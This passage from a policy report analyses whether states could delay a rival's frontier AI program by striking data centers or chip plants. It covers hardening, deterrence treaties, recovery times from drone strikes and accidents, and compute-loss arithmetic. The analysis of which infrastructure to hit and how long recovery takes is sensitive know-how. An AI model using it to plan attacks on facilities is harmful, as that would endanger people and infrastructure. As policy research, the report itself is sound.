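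Splitting up a fab is also costly. A wafer returns to the same types of machine many times, so four small fabs would each need a nearly complete set, including some of the most expensive machines in the world, and many would stand idle for part of the day. A data center owner who builds four small sites instead of one large one buys roughly the same number of chips and mainly loses some efficiency.

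Governments therefore try to protect the supply of chips more than the buildings. Taiwan relies on the air defenses that cover the whole island. Chipmakers keep reserves of materials, though some chemicals spoil within months. A country can also stockpile finished AI chips, which would let a program keep growing for a while after the plants stopped. But the chips go unused while stored and lose value with each new generation.

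The main long-term protection is a second site. The United States passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to subsidize domestic plants, and TSMC is building several in Arizona. It announced the first in 2020 and started volume production there more than four years later. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote in 2025 that President Trump was dismantling the CHIPS Act and preferred to use tariffs as an incentive.

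### If the defender has five years

In five years, the owner could build two or three ordinary data centers in succession. It does not have to rebuild its existing sites, because most of the chips in use by then will have arrived after the warning and can go into smaller or better protected buildings from the start. It could also finish a buried site if the low end of the MAIM estimate is right.

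A chip manufacturer could open one round of plants at second sites in about five years if it and the government started immediately. The new plants would be as large and visible as the old ones, and they would depend on memory and packaging that might still come from the original locations.

Physical protection therefore reduces the appeal of striking data centers more than that of striking chip plants. The advantage of striking chip plants is smaller against an American program, because new plants in Arizona would force an attacker to hit the United States itself instead of Taiwan. A second site would change less for a Chinese program, because China's domestic plants are already on its own territory.

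A defender may also decide not to use the five years. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a program against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that it would badly hurt competitiveness. An AI company that spreads out its chips while its competitors build huge campuses may fall behind them. Governments may have to pay for the protection or order it. The UAE can do this more easily than most because a member of its ruling family controls G42.

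### Should states agree not to harden?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states refrain from fortifying their data centers. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They also suggest putting data centers in remote places, so that an attack would harm fewer bystanders.

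The reasoning is that a state that can stop a rival's project at any time has less need to act early. If the rival starts building a bunker, the state has to consider striking before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its program despite warnings gives "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions, and they expect a secretive, fortified race to produce panic. One reader who defended the paper online argued that states might agree to centralize their compute to stay vulnerable to each other.

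Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe the opposite policy, in which the United States could harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and commit itself to massive retaliation for any attack. Part of this is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. They admit that the policy is risky but doubt that it is riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. The policy would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American lead, which mutual vulnerability gives up.

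An agreement to stay exposed to attack would be hard to reach because the United States has so much more compute than China and would give up far more by signing. The same imbalance makes the offer attractive to China. A leading country that feared losing control of its own AI systems might accept it anyway.

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind Iran or a terrorist group. To protect against them, a treaty could permit light air defense against drones while prohibiting deep burial, so that data centers stay vulnerable to a superpower's missiles. The 1972 treaty made a similar compromise by allowing each side a limited number of interceptors. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build wider defenses.

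Limits on dispersal would be the hardest part of such a treaty to write. A company would struggle to explain a cavern dug for a gigawatt of chips as ordinary business, but companies already spread out their data centers to get cheaper power and faster grid connections. An inspector could not easily tell whether a company had opened ten smaller sites to save money or to survive an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay exposed to attack, but they want Western countries to make their chip supply more secure in case of a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. Chip plants on American soil would also make it harder for a rival to slow an American program by cutting off its chips. A rival that accepted the bargain on data centers could reasonably ask for a similar one on chip plants.

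## How long does it take to replace a destroyed data center or chip plant?

If an attack gets through, how long a site stops working depends mostly on what survives. In a short interruption, the site loses power or shuts down for safety, but its equipment still works. In a partial loss, some of the equipment is destroyed. After a total loss, the owner has to rebuild, on the same land or elsewhere.

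Two wars in 2026 produced the first real evidence on damaged data centers. The evidence on chip plants comes mostly from earthquakes, fires and power failures. Nobody has destroyed a giant AI data center or a leading-edge fab, so estimates of the time to replace one are based on how long such sites take to build.

### Building a data center

A very large data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, and a lot of that time is spent waiting. Epoch AI's late-2025 projections for individual gigawatt sites ranged from about one year to more than three and a half years.

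The fastest well-documented case is Colossus 1 in Memphis. According to its owner and Nvidia, its first 100,000 GPUs were running 122 days after work began, and training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. The owner doubled the cluster in another 92 days. It didn't have to put up a building because it took over an empty appliance factory, and it ran gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

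A program that had just lost a data center could copy much of this, and would have a strong motive to. It might also still have its grid connection, its permits and some undamaged halls. But it would need new chips. The bank UBS estimated that the wait for an H100 was 8 to 11 months in late 2023, and a few months later it was down to 3 or 4. A large customer, or one with government backing, can usually get chips sooner by making other buyers wait longer.

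Russia builds more slowly and on a smaller scale. Yandex, the country's largest technology company, began its Kaluga data center in 2022 and opened the first phase in December 2023, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. In October 2024 the grid operator reported connecting the site with a maximum load of 49 of the planned 63 megawatts. A site with about 5 percent of the power of Colossus 2 took two years or more to get most of its planned grid capacity.

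### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers meant to fail independently. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* describes the two Emirati zones as significantly impaired, while the third kept running with some services affected.

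Amazon's first estimates were vague and proved far too optimistic. It expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity, though it warned that recovery would be prolonged (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). Drones struck Bahrain again in April (Tangermann, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026). A second Bahraini zone went down and took the whole region offline.

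The sites were still offline in mid-September, six months after the first strikes, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones of its UAE region (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

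Work was continuing on the other two Emirati zones and on the systems that all three share. At least one of those two presumably escaped a direct hit in March but still needed work half a year later. Amazon promised updates on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no completion date for either.

Amazon may well have repaired its data centers more slowly than it could have, so six months isn't a reliable estimate of how long repairs take. The war was still going on, and Markovic thinks further attacks on the sites are likely. A company has little reason to rush expensive servers into a building that might burn again, especially when most of its customers have already moved to other regions. A government that saw its AI program as a matter of survival would accept risks that Amazon wouldn't.

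The Gulf sites were also ordinary cloud data centers with many small customers, and much of the permanent loss was data that customers had not copied elsewhere. A frontier AI developer usually keeps copies of its models at other sites, so its lasting loss would be the chips.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's five Russian data centers in four days: Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely, and Kaluga lost several modules, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*. The strikes followed a Russian campaign that had damaged or destroyed the Ukrainian data centers of at least eight companies since September 23, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

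Satellite images of Vladimir showed hits on five of the nine buildings and both data sections out of action, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. The same article reports an estimate by a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business that Yandex had lost at least half of its computing power. This is an informed guess, since he no longer works there.

Yandex restored its services much faster than Amazon did, mainly by using other sites. Its key services were available again by the end of October. Engineers opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). For its file storage service, Yandex rebuilt racks of drives and pieced together damaged files from fragments, restoring access to 99.99 percent of the data by the end of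 November.

Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The company, quoted by Interfax, blamed the loss of the rest on critical equipment damage and on customers who had no backups. At the end of October, Yandex also withdrew its financial forecast for 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

Yandex's recovery did not require the damaged buildings to reopen. Centrum.cz reports that Russian media expected repairs to take months, and in November Yandex was still spreading its computing over new locations. The recovery shows how fast a company can restore a service when it has capacity elsewhere. An AI program would need to replace the capacity itself, and the recovery is weaker evidence of how long that takes.

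Some strikes cause even less disruption. A drone hit a data center belonging to the Russian social media company VK on October 18, and VK said its services kept running normally.

### The supercomputers that may have survived

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one, called Galushkin, in Vladimir. Both sites had shut down, and most outside observers assumed the supercomputers were lost. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the Sasovo fire that the machines there had probably not survived.

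On October 26 Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, where they would soon start work, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026). If so, the company dismantled and moved them within about two weeks of the last strike. The claim is plausible, since a fire in one hall can leave the next one intact. But Yandex is the only source, and it made the announcement three days before an earnings report, when it had a strong incentive to sound reassuring.

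If the machines had burned, Yandex could not simply have ordered new ones. They run on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. The United States has restricted exports to Russia of the A100, its successor the H100 and any system containing them. Centrum.cz concludes that no budget would let Yandex buy an identical cluster legally and quickly. One supercomputer specialist also pointed to a worldwide backlog in chips and other components, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Sberbank, Yandex's main domestic rival, calls chip imports the main bottleneck for Russian AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

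Yandex's AI training fleet is small, though. Galushkin has 1,088 A100s and reaches 16.02 petaflops, and the three supercomputers together reach 50.36. If the other two have the same ratio of chips to measured performance, the three have about 3,400 A100s. An A100 has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so the whole fleet comes to around 1,100 H100-equivalents, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2.

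Russia could probably find a thousand H100s through intermediaries, since smugglers have brought many times that number of chips into China. It could also use Chinese chips instead, as Tom's Hardware expects it would have to. Sanctions would make replacement slow and expensive, but a determined government could manage it at this scale. Replacing a hundred thousand chips that way would be much harder.

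### Building a chip plant

A company that loses a fab has to construct a building, fill it with machines and then tune the process until enough of the chips work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average was about 19 months in Japan, 20 in South Korea, just over 21 in Taiwan, 23 in China and 24 in the United States. The American average rose to about 30 months for fabs built in the 2010s.

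Exyte, a German company that builds chip plants, said in 2024 that building one takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. It attributed Taiwan's speed to quick permits and round-the-clock construction.

TSMC's own record gives a fairer comparison, because one company managed every project.

| TSMC plant | Construction began | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18) | January 2018 | first half of 2020 | a little over 2 years |
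| Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| Arizona, United States | April 2021 | late 2024 | about 3½ years |

The Arizona plant was late partly because TSMC could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. The Kumamoto plant makes older kinds of chips, which are easier to make.

An advanced fab also has to wait for lithography machines. ASML typically takes 12 to 18 months to deliver an extreme-ultraviolet machine after an order. It sold 44 of them in 2024, and a single large fab can use a dozen or more. The owner can order them when construction starts, so the wait overlaps with the building time. But ASML's customers book its output well ahead, so a chipmaker replacing a lost fab would need machines already promised to others. Its competitors might give up their places in the queue if their governments pressed them to. If several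 fabs were lost at once, ASML could not supply them all quickly even if its other customers agreed to wait.

China could not join this queue. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme-ultraviolet machines there, and since 2023 it has also restricted sales of the best machines of the previous type. SMIC makes its advanced chips on equipment it bought earlier. If it lost a fab and the machines inside, it would have to use machines from its other plants, stockpiled machines, or Chinese equipment that is still unproven for this work. SMIC's position would resemble Yandex's with its A100s, except that ASML's machines are too large to smuggle and need the company's engineers to install them.

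The last step is raising the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new plant begins with a poor yield and improves it by finding the sources of defects one at a time. This goes faster when the company copies a process that already works elsewhere. TSMC ran its first trial wafers in Arizona in the spring of 2024, and by the autumn Bloomberg reported that the yield there was about four percentage points better than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Samsung started making 3-nanometer chips in 2022 with a process that was new to everyone, and it was still struggling with the yield more than two years later.

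TSMC's experience in Arizona therefore suggests that getting from first wafers to good yields takes about half a year if engineers who know the process are available. If an attack killed or scattered those engineers, or destroyed the only fab that ran the process, nobody can say with much confidence how long reaching good yields would take.

Estimates of how long it would take to recover from the worst case, the loss of all Taiwan's chip plants, vary widely. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Others in the industry have guessed a decade or more. The lower estimate mostly covers buildings and machines, while the higher one also includes the loss of the workforce's experience.

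### When a chip plant stops or burns

A chip plant that is damaged rather than destroyed can restart within days. On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck off its east coast, and TSMC evacuated some of its fabs. TSMC said more than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It put its loss at about 3 billion Taiwan dollars, or a little over $90 million.

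TSMC had learned from earlier earthquakes. The 1999 earthquake, which killed about 2,400 people, cut power to the chip plants in Hsinchu for days, and they took weeks to return to normal. After a smaller earthquake near Tainan in February 2016, TSMC expected almost no effect on its shipments, but it then found much more damage to wafers, and some deliveries were weeks late.

The winter power cut at Samsung's Austin plant in 2021 broke very little equipment, but output took about six weeks to return to nearly normal. Samsung estimated the damage at 300 to 400 billion won (roughly $270 to $360 million), mostly for wafers it had to discard. Because a wafer spends months in the fab, a stoppage can affect customers well after the machines restart.

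The fire at Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars, is the best-documented partial loss. It broke out on March 19, 2021, in a clean room at the company's plant in Naka, north of Tokyo, and burned about 600 square meters, around 5 percent of that floor. Smoke and soot spread much further. Renesas first counted 11 damaged machines and later 23. It restarted production after four weeks and returned to its earlier output on June 24, a little over three months after the fire. Carmakers, which were already short of chips, sent people to help.

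The same plant had suffered a worse disaster in March 2011, when the great earthquake damaged the building and much of the equipment. At one point around 2,500 people a day, many of them from Renesas's customers, were working on repairs. The plant resumed some production in June and returned to its earlier capacity at the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake. In both cases the building survived and the company could still get replacement machines, some of them secondhand. Used equipment exists for the fairly old types of chip that Renesas makes, but a leading-edge fab would find very little secondhand.

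A fire damaged SK Hynix's memory plant in Wuxi, China, in September 2013. The company restarted part of the plant within days, but full recovery took months, and memory prices rose sharply worldwide. The plant made ordinary memory, since high-bandwidth memory was only just being developed.

The case closest to a total loss was an October 2020 fire at a plant in Nobeoka, Japan, owned by Asahi Kasei Microdevices, which made chips for audio equipment and cars. The fire burned for several days. Instead of waiting to rebuild, the company arranged for other chipmakers, including Renesas, to produce its designs. Its customers spent months redesigning products or looking for substitutes.

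Chip plants differ most from data centers in how hard it is to move their work elsewhere. Yandex could move its workload to another building in two weeks because a program that runs on one server will usually run on another. A chip design is adapted to one company's manufacturing process, so moving it to another company's fab can take a year or more of redesign and testing. The other fab also needs spare capacity, and in 2026 plants capable of making frontier AI chips had very little.

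### Attacks on Russian chip plants

Ukraine has also attacked chip plants deliberately. The clearest case is Kremniy El in Bryansk, near the Ukrainian border, which makes electronic components largely for the Russian military. Ukraine has struck it several times since 2023. After a drone attack in January 2025, the company said production buildings and a warehouse were damaged and that it had suspended work. Drones have also reached Zelenograd, the center of the Russian chip industry, outside Moscow.

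These attacks are weak evidence of how long a frontier fab would take to replace. Kremniy El makes components with large, older circuits, on machines that are simpler and easier to replace than those in an AI chip plant. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has given a reliable account of how much output was lost or when it came back, and Russia has reason to understate the damage while Ukraine has reason to overstate it. Ukraine has attacked the plant repeatedly, which suggests that the plant had at least partly recovered between attacks, but could also mean that the earlier strikes did less damage than Ukraine claimed.

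### The ranges

The first estimates in these cases were often wrong. Amazon, Renesas and, in 2016, TSMC all found more damage than they first reported. Outsiders may have made the opposite error with Yandex's supercomputers, counting working machines as lost. Estimates made in the first week after a strike will probably need revising.

In the table, "observed" times come from real stoppages. "Estimated" times are based on how long it takes to build a new site, adjusted for what the owner might keep or lose. The figures for total loss assume that the owner keeps its staff, can buy what it needs and is not attacked again while rebuilding.

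| Site and damage | Time to recover | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, short interruption | no noticeable stoppage to a few weeks | Partly observed: VK reported no interruption, and Yandex says it moved its machines in about two weeks. The upper end is an estimate. |
| Data center, partial loss | several months to more than six | Observed but incomplete: Amazon's Emirati zones had not fully recovered after six months, in a continuing war. |
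| Data center, total loss | about 4 months to 3 years, if new chips are available | Estimated from construction times. The low end needs an existing building and quick power. |
| Chip plant, short interruption | 3 days to about 6 weeks | Observed: TSMC in 2024, Samsung in 2021. |
| Chip plant, partial loss | 3 to 6 months or more | Observed at Renesas in 2021 and 2011, for older types of chip. Longer for a leading-edge fab, by estimate. |
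| Chip plant, total loss | 2 to 4 years, including time to reach good yields | Estimated from construction times. Longer for a Chinese plant that cannot buy foreign machines. |
| Many chip plants at once | at least 3 years, possibly more than 10 | Estimated, with wide disagreement. |

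## Which loss matters more as time passes, existing chips or future ones?

An attack on data centers causes its full loss of compute on the first day, while closing chip plants causes a loss that starts at zero and grows every month as expected chips fail to arrive. The loss from closing plants eventually exceeds the loss from attacking data centers, and how soon depends mostly on how fast the compute stock is growing.

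### How fast the stock is growing

Until recently, the usual estimate was that AI compute doubles every seven months. Epoch AI got this number by fitting a trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022, which had grown 3.3-fold a year. That trend includes the 2023 boom, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so Epoch AI now puts the doubling time at nine months.

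Both figures are for the flow of new chips, not the stock. If the flow grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, but when the flow's growth slows, the stock grows somewhat faster than the flow for a while. That seems to have happened here. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

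Nine months is therefore the best current figure for the doubling time, and the calculations below use it. The longer-term rate is similar, with the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or doubling every ten months.

### The arithmetic

The following formulas are this report's own arithmetic, not a published model. S<sub>0</sub> is the stock on the day of the attack, and T is its doubling time in months. Without an attack, the stock after t months would be S<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/T</sup>.

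Suppose an attack destroys a share f of the stock and production continues on trend. The destroyed chips stay missing, but every new chip arrives on schedule, so the stock is:

S<sub>0</sub> × (2<sup>t/T</sup> − f)

Now suppose the attack leaves the stock alone and stops a share p of production. By month t the stock would have gained S<sub>0</sub> × (2<sup>t/T</sup> − 1), and the program receives only the remaining share of that, 1 − p. The stock is:

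S<sub>0</sub> × (1 + (1 − p)(2<sup>t/T</sup> − 1))

After the attack on data centers, the program is always short by the same number of chips, f × S<sub>0</sub>. After the attack on plants, the shortfall starts at zero and keeps growing. The two are equal when:

t = T × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + f/p)

If f and p are the same, this is exactly one doubling time, or nine months, because in that time the plants make as many chips as were in the whole stock at the start. Closing every plant for nine months therefore means losing as many chips as destroying every data center.

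If f and p differ, the crossover moves. The loss from stopping nine tenths of production would match the loss from destroying half the stock after a little under six months. The loss from stopping half of production would take more than 13 months to match the loss from destroying nine tenths of the stock.

Sales figures give a rough check. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, shows Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the roughly 4.5 million shipped by the companies it covers. If deliveries kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, chipmakers would need a little over eight months to ship another 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as they had sold by the end of 2025.

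Actual deliveries grow much less smoothly than in the formula. Shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An attack just before such a jump would cause a larger loss of future chips than the trend suggests.

### Losing nine tenths

In this example, f and p are both 0.9. The delay at a given moment is how long ago the program would have reached its current compute on the old trend. Nine months after losing nine tenths of its stock, for instance, the program has 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 times S<sub>0</sub>. On the old trend, it would have reached that level about five weeks after the attack, so it is almost eight months behind.

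| Time since the attack | Delay if nine tenths of the stock is lost | Delay if nine tenths of production is lost | Delay if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months (3.3T) | none | 30 months (3.3T) |
| 9 months (T) | 8 months (0.86T) | 8 months (0.86T) | 30 months |
| 18 months (2T) | 3 months (0.37T) | 15 months (1.6T) | 30 months |
| 27 months (3T) | 1½ months (0.17T) | 20 months (2.2T) | 30 months |

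With a seven-month doubling time, every figure in months would be about a fifth smaller, and the crossover would come after seven months.

If the program loses both, the attack on data centers cuts its starting stock and the attack on plants keeps it from catching up. It has one tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had for as long as the plants are closed. Its stock still doubles every nine months, but it stays 3.3 doublings behind, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

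The 30 months in the top row is an overestimate for an attack at the end of 2025, because compute was growing faster before then. The deliveries in Epoch AI's table add up to a tenth of the end-2025 stock by early 2024, so destroying nine tenths of that stock would have set the world back by about 23 months. The estimates for later dates depend less on that earlier growth.

The delay also depends on how much compute the program needs. If it needs only its current compute, losing nine tenths of the stock delays it by a little over eight months, and losing the plants causes no delay. If it needs twice as much, losing the stock delays it by about five months and losing the plants by about 22. If it needs ten times as much, the delays are one month and 29 months. Losing the plants causes the longer delay for any program that needs more than 1.1 times its current compute. The long delays assume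 that the plants stay closed until the program reaches its target, which takes almost five years in the last case.

### Chips already on the way

The formula for closed plants assumes that the supply of working chips falls on the day of the attack, but many chips have left the factory and are not running yet. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation lagged sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lagged by two. That would leave about 4 to 8 million in transit, in warehouses or in servers not yet switched on.

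This lag may be getting shorter. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a lag of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. Later that year, it said the lag was down to weeks. These figures leave out the time chips spend with server makers, so the full lag is probably longer.

There are also unfinished chips. If an attack closes only the logic fabs, packaging plants can still finish the processors they have already received.

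If chips already on the way keep the stock growing normally for L months after the plants close, the crossover comes at T × log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>L/T</sup> + f/p). When f and p are equal, a three-month lag moves the crossover from nine months to about ten and a half, and a six-month lag to about twelve.

Chips on the way also help a program that has lost its data centers. With 16 million H100-equivalents running and 4 million on the way, an attack that destroyed nine tenths of the running chips would leave 1.6 million. The 4 million new chips could more than triple that within a quarter, if the owners had somewhere to install them.

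### Wear

The formulas assume that chips never wear out. This hardly matters while plants are running, because new chips far outnumber worn-out ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly account for retirements, and it notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever failed.

Chip wear matters more if no new chips arrive. If every chip lasted exactly six years and the plants stayed closed for two, the stock would shrink by only about 2 percent, because few chips are old enough to fail that soon. If every chip lasted three years, it would shrink by about 36 percent. Epoch AI calls the exact lifespan controversial. The 36 percent drop would add considerably to the harm from closing the plants, but mostly after the first year, when the closures are already the greater loss. The owner would probably also keep old chips running longer if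 it could not replace them.

### When buildings or power are scarcer than chips

The formula for lost data centers assumes that new chips will have data centers to run in. For that, the program only has to finish the buildings it had already planned for those chips, without replacing the destroyed ones. But companies often build new halls next to old ones, on the same grid connection. An attack that destroyed a campus could therefore also destroy space for chips that had not been made yet, and the loss would then fade more slowly than the table shows.

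If power and buildings are already the bottleneck, closing chip plants would have little effect at first, because the program would still have a stockpile of uninstalled chips to use up. Martin Alderson, a technology commentator, writes in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that the supply of power will probably decide how fast new chips come online. Construction also shows some signs of trouble. Uptime Intelligence's *UII UPDATE 483* (2026) cites figures from the real estate firm CBRE showing that capacity under construction in North America's main data center markets fell from 6.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 6 at the end of 2025.

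CoreWeave's shorter installation times are evidence that its stock of unused chips is not growing, though this is only one company. Even a program that is short of power needs new chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. OpenAI's data center power roughly tripled in 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold, by Epoch AI's estimate. A company that could get no more power could still replace old chips with new ones in the same building, as long as chip factories were still operating.

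A shortage of power therefore makes data centers more valuable targets than the formulas imply, and delays the point at which closed chip plants matter more than lost data centers. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because nobody outside the companies knows how many finished chips are waiting for power.

### If growth slows

Growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this within the period since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

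Money is the better reason to expect a slowdown. Companies' total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of that year, five of the largest American technology companies would be spending more than their operations bring in. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or slow down.

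Even with flat spending, computing power would keep growing, because chips' performance per dollar is rising. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala finds that it has risen by an average of 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the new computing power a constant budget buys would double every 1.7 years.

In the extreme case, plants would deliver the same amount of compute each month forever, at the rate on the day of the attack. New chips would then take T/ln 2, or 1.44 doubling times, to match the existing stock, which is 13 months instead of nine. So the crossover does not depend much on whether growth continues. Growth matters more for how well a program recovers from losing its data centers. Without growth, the program would need almost twelve months to regain its old level of compute, instead of a little over eight. Its delay would then stay at almost twelve months instead of shrinking, because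 the plants would never produce chips any faster.

An attack could itself cause a slowdown, because investors may not want to pay for expensive buildings that an enemy has just shown it can destroy, unless the government takes on the risk. The formula would then underestimate the harm from an attack on data centers.

### A country that gets part of world output

The formulas work for a single country if S<sub>0</sub>, T and p describe that country's own stock and supply. About 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI.

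A country can lose a larger or smaller share of its chip supply than the world does, because the remaining chips can go to different buyers. Suppose attacks stopped nine tenths of world production. If the United States took all of the remaining tenth, its supply would fall by 86 percent instead of 90. If China got the remaining tenth, it would lose nothing, but American export controls make that very unlikely. More plausibly, China's imports would fall almost to zero.

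Closing China's own plants would have a different effect, because if China relied only on Huawei, its existing chips would matter for more than twice as long as in the worldwide calculation. In Epoch AI's sales data, Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in each quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would need almost two years to produce as much compute as Chinese companies already owned at the end of 2025, about a million H100-equivalents. The quarterly figures may be flat partly because Epoch AI spreads its estimates evenly over the quarters when it has only yearly or half-yearly ones.

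Any estimate of China's loss also has to account for smuggled chips, which an attack on Chinese plants would not stop. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Ignoring the cost of other server parts, the gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, close to the number of chips Huawei shipped in a single quarter.

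A single company's compute can also grow faster than its country's. OpenAI's has doubled about every six months, partly because the company has been taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025 it used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation, and the five AI developers with the most chips together probably used less than half. A leading program could therefore keep growing for some time after the plants closed by renting chips now used for other work, so the formulas overstate how quickly the loss of new production would slow it.

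### When the plants reopen

The table assumes the plants stay closed. Chip plants have often recovered within weeks or months when an accident left the building standing, and a short closure sets an AI program back much less than losing the data centers does.

If an attack stops nine tenths of chip production, the number of missing chips grows until production returns to its old trend. A six-week closure, about as long as Samsung's in Texas in 2021, would prevent the production of chips equal to about a tenth of the stock at the time of the attack. The loss would be about half the stock after six months and nine tenths after nine months, the same as from the attack on data centers. After two years, the low end of the estimate for rebuilding a destroyed plant, it would be almost five times the stock. An attack on data centers could not destroy that much compute, because most of it would not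 have been built yet.

An attack on chip plants is worse for the program than an equally large attack on data centers only if the plants stay closed for longer than about nine months. Damage that takes a few months to repair would therefore not be worse, but destroying a leading-edge fab almost certainly would be if other plants cannot make up for the lost output.

The delay after that depends on how much the plants produce when they reopen. With the two-year closure, the program is about 18 months behind on the day they reopen. If the plants immediately produce as much as they would have without the attack, the delay falls to less than five months within a year, because new chips soon outnumber the missing ones. If they reopen at the output they had on the day of the attack and then grow at the usual pace, the delay grows to about 21 months after a year and gradually approaches 24, the full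 length of the closure.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Chip designers would keep working during the closure, so the reopened plants could make better chips than before. But the chipmaker would have missed two years of expansion, and it would have to order the machines for that expansion from suppliers already struggling to replace the ones it lost.

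## How long would each option delay a frontier AI program that adapts?

The stock-and-flow arithmetic assumes that the attacked program installs whatever chips still arrive and otherwise carries on as before. A real program would try to make up for its losses. It could write more efficient software, drop paying customers to free chips for research, or persuade its government to take chips from other companies.

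The strike simulation in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* (2026) is the most detailed published attempt to estimate the delay with these reactions included. Oscar Delaney, one of MAIM's critics, was a mentor on the project, and Adam Khoja, one of its defenders, gave feedback. The code and an interactive version are public, so readers can change the assumptions.

### How the simulation works

The author first picks the AI system that the attacker wants to prevent and expresses it as the amount of effective compute needed to train it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. The targets correspond to two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress: a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.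 The delay is how much later the program has enough effective compute to train such a system.

To forecast each country's chips, the simulation takes world growth from a compute forecast by Romeo Dean and uses Epoch AI's data to divide the compute among countries and among large and small sites. For software, it uses the AI Futures Project's model, in which algorithms improve faster with more compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas and AI systems increasingly design and run the tests.

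The author simulates an attack by removing chips from the forecast and finding the new date when the program reaches its target. The runs differ in how much of the country's compute the attack destroys, whether it also hits the supply chain, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the government then gives the surviving chips to the leading project.

In this forecast, an AI able to easily match an expert virologist would need about ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) more effective compute than GPT-4. Hardware will probably supply no more than three of those orders of magnitude by 2030, so better software would have to supply most of the rest.

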